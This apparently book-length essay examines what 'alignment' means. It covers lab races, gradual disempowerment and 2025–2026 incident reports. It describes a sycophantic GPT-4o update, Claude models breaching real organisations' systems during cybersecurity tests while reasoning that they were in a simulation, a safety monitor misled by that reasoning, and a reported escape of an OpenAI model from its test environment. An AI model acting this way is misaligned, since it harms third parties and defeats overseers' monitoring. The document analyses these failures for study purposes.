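People who disagree about a decision may still agree on how to make it. LaCroix discusses a "fair process" view, which he attributes to Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, under which an AI system can count as aligned if people chose its goals by a procedure they consider legitimate. If people would all rather accept any of the options than go on arguing, choosing a procedure is partly a coordination problem, and talking can help. LaCroix answers that engineers may still specify the chosen goal badly, and that people may be unable to check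 the result, but no voting procedure could be expected to solve those problems. His more serious objection is that in real institutions, people with more power and expertise have more influence over the procedure itself.

### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix argues that misalignment is structural, meaning it results from the conditions under which people delegate tasks to AI. He describes three "axes" along which it can arise and applies all of them to predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur to guide police patrols.

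| Axis | What can go wrong | Example from policing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | The formal goal is a poor stand-in for the real one | The city wants less crime, but the software learns from arrests |
| Information | People cannot see or check what the system is doing | The city cannot tell how the software produced a forecast |
| Principals | The people involved want different things | The police are satisfied, but residents object to constant patrols |

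The first problem can sustain itself. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a year, and police make arrests in proportion to their patrols. If they send 60 per cent of patrols to the northern district, they might make 60 arrests there and 40 in the south. Software trained on these figures will rate the north as more dangerous. If the police keep the same split, next year's arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. If they send even more patrols north, the apparent difference will grow, even though the two districts still have equal crime.

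LaCroix borrows three problems from economics for the information axis. The city may be unable to verify whether a patrol prevented a crime, observe how the software works, or assess its quality before buying it. He also places inner alignment on this axis, which is questionable. Better information would have helped the password-reset bot's engineers discover that it had learned the wrong goal, closing tickets, but the goal would still have been wrong until they changed it.

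On the principals axis, he distinguishes "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups can overlap, but the residents of a heavily patrolled district may have no say in the crime-forecasting software used there. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much policing they should have to accept.

The framework clears up part of the confusion by distinguishing a badly written goal from a dispute over whose goal to pursue. It also suggests different remedies for each axis. Regulators and liability rules can influence objectives, audits and incident reports can provide information, and public consultation can give stakeholders a say.

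However, LaCroix calls all of these problems misalignment and concludes that governance is the "primary medium" of alignment. He also discusses underpaid data workers, the use of people's work without their consent, and the carbon footprint of training. These may be serious wrongs, but training a model emits the same amount of carbon whatever goal the model ends up with. If "misaligned" covers all of this, a listener learns little from the word except that someone has grounds for complaint.

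LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment becomes harder as AI systems become more general, spread more widely and affect a greater variety of people. His example of an easier case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow task and few people with a direct stake in it. The hypothesis is plausible, but LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment when the objective is complex, because people could use a reliable measure to write a better objective. If he is right, it is hard to see how anyone could test the hypothesis on the systems that matter most.

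### Which problem comes first?

Technical researchers can reply that making an AI reliably follow anyone's intent is a separate problem, and that it comes first. Christiano took a similar position when people complained about ChatGPT's refusals. Korinek and Balwit's analysis partly supports this. They write that if society had a complete set of preferences and ran the AI system itself, only the challenges of direct alignment would remain. The password-reset bot is a good example. Its owners, engineers and customers all wanted problems solved, so choosing whose values it should follow would not have helped.

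Not everyone accepts this reply. A forum post, *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, asks whether alignment is supposed to make AI generally beneficial or was only ever about aligning it with "its corporate controllers". Critics can also answer that nobody trains a model to follow "anyone's" intent, because developers have to use particular data and raters, and these already settle whose intent counts, as OpenAI's labellers and their instructions did for InstructGPT. LaCroix similarly argues that whoever designs a benchmark decides which errors matter. Even the chatbot that faced a three-way split relied on its earlier training, which somebody had chosen.

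The critics are right about any particular model, but less clearly right about alignment methods. OpenAI could have used the same algorithm with different labellers, and a technique for detecting that a model has learned the wrong goal could help a company, a government or a residents' association. Whoever controls the training benefits most from such techniques, though, so technical progress can make conflicts over values more important.

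It can also make a conflict easier to resolve. In 2020, Zuckerberg reportedly set the condition that a fix should not reduce engagement much, and some fixes may meet it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence that showing people fewer posts with anti-democratic attitudes had no measurable effect on engagement. When a fix does reduce engagement, engineers can estimate the loss, but the company or its regulators have to decide whether to accept it.

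## Debates about races between developers and the slow loss of human influence

A company willing to give up some profit for safety may still refuse to do so alone, because a less careful rival could overtake it. People often discuss this problem as part of AI alignment, but obedient AI systems would not end a race between laboratories, because each system would help its own laboratory compete if told to.

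### Two kinds of race

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are each building a powerful model. A careful laboratory takes the time to check what its model has learned, block misuse and protect the model from theft, while a fast one skips much of this. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B, counting profit, influence and safety together.

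| | B is careful | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. So both are fast and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

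Now suppose that overtaking a careful rival is worth less, perhaps because both laboratories are more afraid of an accident with their own model.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* if it is careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it is fast, so it should be careful if *p* is more than one half. Two laboratories that would both prefer to be careful may therefore race because each thinks the other probably will.

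The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt can both produce a coordination failure, because in either game the laboratories would accept a rule that made everyone careful. Without one, they lack an incentive to be careful in the prisoner's dilemma, and they lack trust that the others will be careful in the stag hunt. Either race can happen even if nobody has given a machine the wrong goal.

### Penalties or reassurance

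A promise does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because A gains by breaking it even if A is certain that B will keep its promise. Somebody has to change the payoffs. If a regulator fines a fast laboratory *f*, A gets 4 − *f* from speed and 3 from care when B is careful, and 2 − *f* from speed and 1 from care when B is fast. Any fine above 1 makes care the better choice either way. Legal liability for accidents could have the same effect.

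Repeated rounds can also help laboratories keep an agreement. A laboratory that breaks it gains 1 in that round, but loses 1 in every later round if its rival responds by going fast from then on. This works only if the rival can see that the agreement was broken and there are later rounds.

In a stag hunt, the laboratories need only reassure each other, but talking may not be enough. Even a laboratory that secretly plans to be fast would promise to be careful, because it gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival is fast, so the rival needs some way to check the promise.

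In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could verify safety commitments (Amodei, 2026). He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the outcome in either table where both sides are careful.

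Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Within a day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that rivals could discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

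*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as wanting someone outside the company to slow the race even before Amodei's essay. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have a downside. Such statements do not show that the laboratories are in a stag hunt and need only a little help. A fast laboratory has a reason to call for restraint in either game, because in both tables it does better if its rival is careful.

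David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, assumes something closer to the prisoner's dilemma. He argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

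Neither table includes anyone outside the laboratories. An agreement that suits both laboratories might suit their customers less, which is why competition law restricts such agreements. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They still wanted shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The public might also want far more care than either laboratory would choose, which would be a conflict of interest between the laboratories and everyone else.

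### How alignment methods change the race

Being careful puts a laboratory at a disadvantage partly because nobody has a quick and reliable way to align a model. Suppose researchers find an easier method, which adds *x* to a careful laboratory's payoff whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A then gets 3 + *x* by being careful against a careful rival and 1 + *x* against a fast one. If *x* is more than 1, each laboratory does better by being careful whatever the other does, and the race ends without a regulator. OpenAI's researchers hoped for something similar when they worked to lower the "alignment tax" on GPT-3.

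However, a laboratory could use the same discovery to make rushing less dangerous. Suppose this adds 1.5 to a fast laboratory's payoffs in the stag hunt. A fast laboratory now gets 4.5 against a careful rival, more than the 4 each gets when both are careful, and two fast laboratories get 3.5 each. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Laboratories that were already racing now get 3.5 instead of 2, but those that had trusted each other and been careful may start to race and drop from 4 to 3.5.

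Research that reveals a danger can make speed less attractive. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to.

A race can also cause a value-specification failure. If a laboratory skips its tests and releases a model that has learned the wrong goal, the harm belongs in the no/no row of the two-question test. Either an agreement to be careful or a model that did what its makers meant could have prevented it. But if criminals steal an obedient model because the laboratory cut back on security, better alignment would not have helped.

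### One developer slows down alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay, from November to January, was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, for example, it would give up half its lead.

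The effect on the world is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's measures and a longer waiting period that Amodei wants legislators to require. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
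| A 14-day wait before each new model may help with capabilities research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90-day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The group thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. Its estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment. All the figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. The delay presumably achieves so little mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the later training run starts from a better design. A company can therefore make a real commercial sacrifice while hardly slowing the technology.

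It isn't certain that Anthropic made a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Three and a half weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described an outside review that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The best evidence of a sacrifice is in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), which reports that the company is moving more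 than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI slowed down its AI training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) puts OpenAI's delay in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI was responding to a failure, whereas Anthropic says it acted in advance.

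Anthropic's position is roughly that everyone should slow down, itself included, but that it won't stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends this with an example. If a company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it moves quickly, but only 60 per cent when a rival does, leaving the race would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound, but the rival may believe the same about itself. Each company would then race to save the world from the other, even if neither cared about profit. To avoid this, they would need to find out whose safety work was better, or agree that both should slow down.

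Amodei also thinks one company can improve the others by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which companies are rewarded for taking care. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

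Lifland doubts that American companies could solve the problem even if they all cooperated. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because it would deny people the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how difficult alignment is. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, as Amodei suggests, a lead of several months would help a lot.

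### Are firms and markets misaligned optimisers?

Some writers think that races like this have a cause older than AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described well a company that pursues growth whatever the harm. In his view, technology executives imagined that a superintelligence would behave this way because they were imagining their own kind of capitalism. He recognised that people in companies can question a goal, but thought capitalism did not reward them for it.

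The comparison explains why replacing a company's staff with kinder people may change little. A manager who turns down a profitable but harmful project may lose the job to somebody who accepts it. The comparison also treats profit as an imperfect proxy of the kind engineers know, since profit often rises when a company serves people well but can also rise when it deceives them.

But a firm has no written objective that corresponds to a reward function. Its charter, its bonus schemes and the law may all require different things. In their 1976 paper on agency costs, Jensen and Meckling warned against asking what a firm's objective is, because they saw a firm as a set of contracts among people with conflicting aims. Calling "Facebook" misaligned over its ranking obscures the fact that some staff wanted a wider fix and Zuckerberg had the power to refuse it.

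Unlike the parts of a reward function, members of a firm can also change its direction or expose what it is doing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post expected somebody at Anthropic to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

A market fits the description even less well, because nobody sets its goals. Legislators write some of its rules, but millions of buyers and sellers pursue their own goals.

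The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a stronger version of the argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that several actors are powerful and none is in charge. In one of his scenarios, companies hand their management to AI systems because automated companies make decisions faster. These companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer tell whether the arrangement is good for them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

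Critch describes a process that reaches the same result whoever takes part, because if one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the argument does not depend on a firm having a mind or a single goal.

One objection is that an AI that really tried to do what its owner wanted would warn the owner, who also needs drinking water. In a prisoner's dilemma the warning would not be enough, since an owner who stops alone loses the business and the water still runs out. But the AI systems might also help the owners draft an agreement and check that everyone kept to it. Obedient AI would then help end the race, provided the owners asked for this help in time.

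### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. They reason in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep it that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
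3. If AI does more of that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system weakens people in the others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

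The third step is the most important. Dockers who strike can close a port, so the port's owners have to listen to them. If obedient machines unload the ships, the former dockers can no longer close the port by striking. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs those citizens to be productive, while one funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care about them or to let them vote. People could lose influence in these ways even if every machine did exactly what its operator intended.

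Kulveit and colleagues note that US workers' share of national output had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If AI increases output to 300 and the workers' share falls to 30 per cent, they receive 90 units. They are richer but direct a much smaller share of economic activity, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 10 per cent, they receive only 30 units. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy, people may struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms, which is absolute disempowerment.

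The workers might have other income, such as dividends or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable. But dividends depend on the state enforcing property rights, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could stop enforcing them.

Competition would push companies to hand over work to AI, much as it pushes laboratories to race. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to those that did not. Governments may also regulate and tax human workers more heavily than the AI systems that replace them. If young people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

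### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". That paper includes feedback that makes the problem worse but omits feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, new laws or a refusal to use the technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may resist it long before that happens.

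Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that this is not certain, because the companies replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička is right that the steps do not amount to a forecast, but he argues only that the future could branch in more ways than they allow. In some of those branches, opposition would come too late or lose. Lotz reported in November 2026 that calls for restrictions on AI were building in Washington, so at least some opposition has started early.

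Institutions also serve people for reasons other than needing their work. Rich countries pay pensions to people who have stopped working, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But pensioners can vote and have working relatives, and Norway had a strong democracy before the oil money arrived. These cases suggest that people can keep their influence after their work becomes less necessary if they secure that influence in law beforehand, but they don't show what happens when almost nobody's work is necessary.

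The most hopeful objection is that people would have obedient AI systems too, which could explain a proposed law to a voter or help a union negotiate. These systems would leave people better informed, but they would not replace the dockers' ability to close the port. They would also help the port's owners, who can probably afford better ones.

### Does it help to call these alignment problems?

Kulveit and colleagues define "alignment" as the degree to which a system, whether an AI or a society, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. This lets them point out that safety research must do more than align each AI with its designers' intentions. Using the same word for AI and society also encourages AI researchers to think about proxies and feedback in institutions, where the same mistakes occur.

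But the definition allows the claim that aligned AI systems misalign the economy, and readers have to work out that "align" refers first to obedience to an operator and then to service to humanity. Amodei's November essay has a milder version of this problem. It discusses how well models are aligned, but also uses the word in the managers' sense when it describes Anthropic giving up revenue to make "a choice aligned with our mission".

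"What humans want" also hides conflicts of interest. The port's owners may want the machines even if the dockers don't. In LaCroix's structural account, too, "misaligned" covers both this kind of disagreement and an error in a system's goal. If everyone will eventually lose, including the owners, the problem is mainly coordination, and an agreement could suit them all. If the owners will gain, explanation will not make them stop, and the dockers need votes or legal rights while they still have some influence.

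"Race" and "loss of bargaining power" are therefore better names for most of what these writers describe. "Alignment" is useful for the part of a race that depends on how long it takes to make a model reliable, because a better method for doing so can change what the laboratories choose. For the rest, the word suggests that a system has a faulty goal that engineers could correct, but the laboratories or the port's owners may be pursuing their goals competently.

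## Incidents and experiments in which both kinds of failure appear

AI developers sometimes publish detailed reports after their systems misbehave. Several from 2025 and 2026 describe people who misunderstood one another or made poor decisions, as well as models that did things nobody wanted. The name a company gave the failure suggested whether to fix the model, the way the staff worked, or both.

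### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In preference training, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

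Changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. Two changes that each move 0.2 of the weight to clicks would both pass if tested separately, but together they make *w* 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores 0.72 against 0.68 for the honest one.

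OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the release. The automated tests looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified flattery as the problem. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of its checks before release.

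The second question of the two-question test is easy to answer because OpenAI's published principles discourage flattery, so a model that did what the company meant would not have caused the harm. The first is harder because the testers did share their doubts, and the company overruled them. But if the testers had also discussed those doubts with the researchers on emotional reliance, somebody might have recognised the problem and asked for a proper test. The case therefore probably belongs in the no/no row, where either repair would have been enough, though the only evidence is OpenAI's own account.

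OpenAI's first post on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "realign the model's behavior", mostly by changing the training and instructions. The second, longer report also blamed the release decision, promised tests for flattery, and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when users liked the model. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the first post thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage, but called the fault itself "an AI personality bug", which treats it as a problem in the model. A DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, instead blamed the company's process, citing "lapses in quality control during the alignment process".

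The first post also offered users more control over the chatbot's personality. This seems the weakest of the fixes, because people who enjoy flattery could choose a flattering personality. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

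Whether Grok did what its goal-setter meant depends on who set the goal. Its answers violated xAI's policies but largely followed the instructions of the person who had edited the prompt, although even that person presumably didn't want the subject raised in conversations about baseball. This was a principal-agent problem between xAI and somebody with access to its systems. xAI treated it as a matter of staff discipline, calling the edit an "unauthorized modification" and promising to review changes to the prompt, publish the prompts, and have staff monitor Grok's answers round the clock.

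On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for about 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, to be engaging, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok also matched the tone of extremist posts. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that its staff disagreed about what they wanted, so this looks like a value-specification failure caused by badly written instructions.

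xAI stressed that the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model", and it removed the instructions. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which is a fault in the model and calls for different training. They were probably both right. The instructions were bad, but a few lines about tone should not be enough to make a model praise Hitler.

Press headlines followed xAI's account more closely in May than in July. In May, TechCrunch repeated the company's explanation about an unauthorised change in its headline, while in July NPR reported in its headline that Grok had "started calling itself 'MechaHitler'". Someone reading the headlines might blame an employee for the first episode and Grok for the second, although people had changed Grok's instructions both times.

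### Claude enters real systems during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. Irregular, an outside partner, had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but internet access was available. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

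The three models that Anthropic has examined in depth behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.
- An internal research model made the same mistake at first, but stopped when it realised that the target was real. This may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted from earlier points.

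Anthropic changed its description of the failure twice in six weeks. In the first description, "harness" means the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's description | Main repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | Check and monitor the test environments, and supervise partners more closely |
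| 31 August | A failure of operational security, plus two alignment issues | Also state limits as instructions, and remove training tasks that reward cheating |
| 9 September | A configuration error that exposed misaligned behaviour | Also train models to stop when a task is impossible, and test for this behaviour before release |

The July description relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation. Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It became more likely to admit that it might be doing harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that had not seen the earlier steps. These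 copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now says that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed.

On Anthropic's account, these incidents belong in the no/no row. Anthropic believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and that a model behaving as its developers meant would have stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The misunderstanding with Irregular therefore can't explain all of the model's bad conduct, and sealing the environments would not have been enough in general.

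People also contributed to the model's recklessness. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only the first of which practised on some impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now calls dropping the tasks a mistake made with imperfect information.

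A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, when it averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released version scored about 4.1, while a copy that trained on more of these special tasks scored about 2.8. The company's choice therefore partly explains the model's conduct. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o when it released the version that people liked using and discounted weak signs of trouble.

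In a simulated version of the test, newer models took severely harmful actions in fewer runs. Mythos 5 took at least one in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret, because the automated examiner was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models misbehaved only after their output had correctly described the situation as fake.

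Journalists disagreed about whether Claude had escaped. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) suggests that the cage needs to be stronger. Semafor described the cage as "essentially being left open", which would mean that somebody needs to check that it is closed. Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) emphasised the models' independence, although people had told them to attack a target.

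The disagreement continued after the September report. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* emphasised recklessness, while The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), combined the two explanations by calling the event a malfunction due to misconfiguration. This is also misleading, because the wrong setting opened the connection but did not make the models reckless.

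None of these labels identifies who should have noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar asked who, "if anyone", had been responsible for reviewing the network logs (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had said in July that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, which is a sensible way to get things fixed but does not answer Casar's question.

### Organisations made of AI agents

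Anthropic also tested whether one of its AI monitors would have caught Mythos 5's actions in these incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of them, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Developers increasingly have AI agents supervise and advise one another and divide up work, so managers' questions about whether the parts of a firm work together now apply to machines too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

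Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal. The researchers based them on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine the discussion before writing its proposal.

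The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, using data in which false stories were more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided the work among several coders, who approved one another's code.

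A language model graded the proposals, using a rubric from consulting competitions for business value and one based on Claude's constitution for ethics. The researchers could score the software directly, by counting views and false articles, or costs and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1: business | Claude Opus 4.1: ethics | Claude Opus 4.5: business | Claude Opus 4.5: ethics |
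| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In all three settings, teams of Opus 4.1 agents got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap in that setting. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without relying on the automated grader also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. These raters were not experts in ethics.

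With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap between the single agent and the team nearly disappeared in two settings. In the third, news recommendations, both improved by the same amount, so the team remained as far behind as before.

The results also varied by developer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but GPT-4.1 did not, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-mini were much less effective than single agents, partly because the model struggled to send emails in the right format. All of these models are now old, so the study is better evidence that such gaps can occur than of their size today.

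### How well-behaved agents make a badly behaved team

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main causes. The first was the division of labour. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics of a proposal, but in a team, an agent that only had to search the web or project the profits usually didn't. When a manager divided the task, any concern missing from the written instructions for a part tended to disappear.

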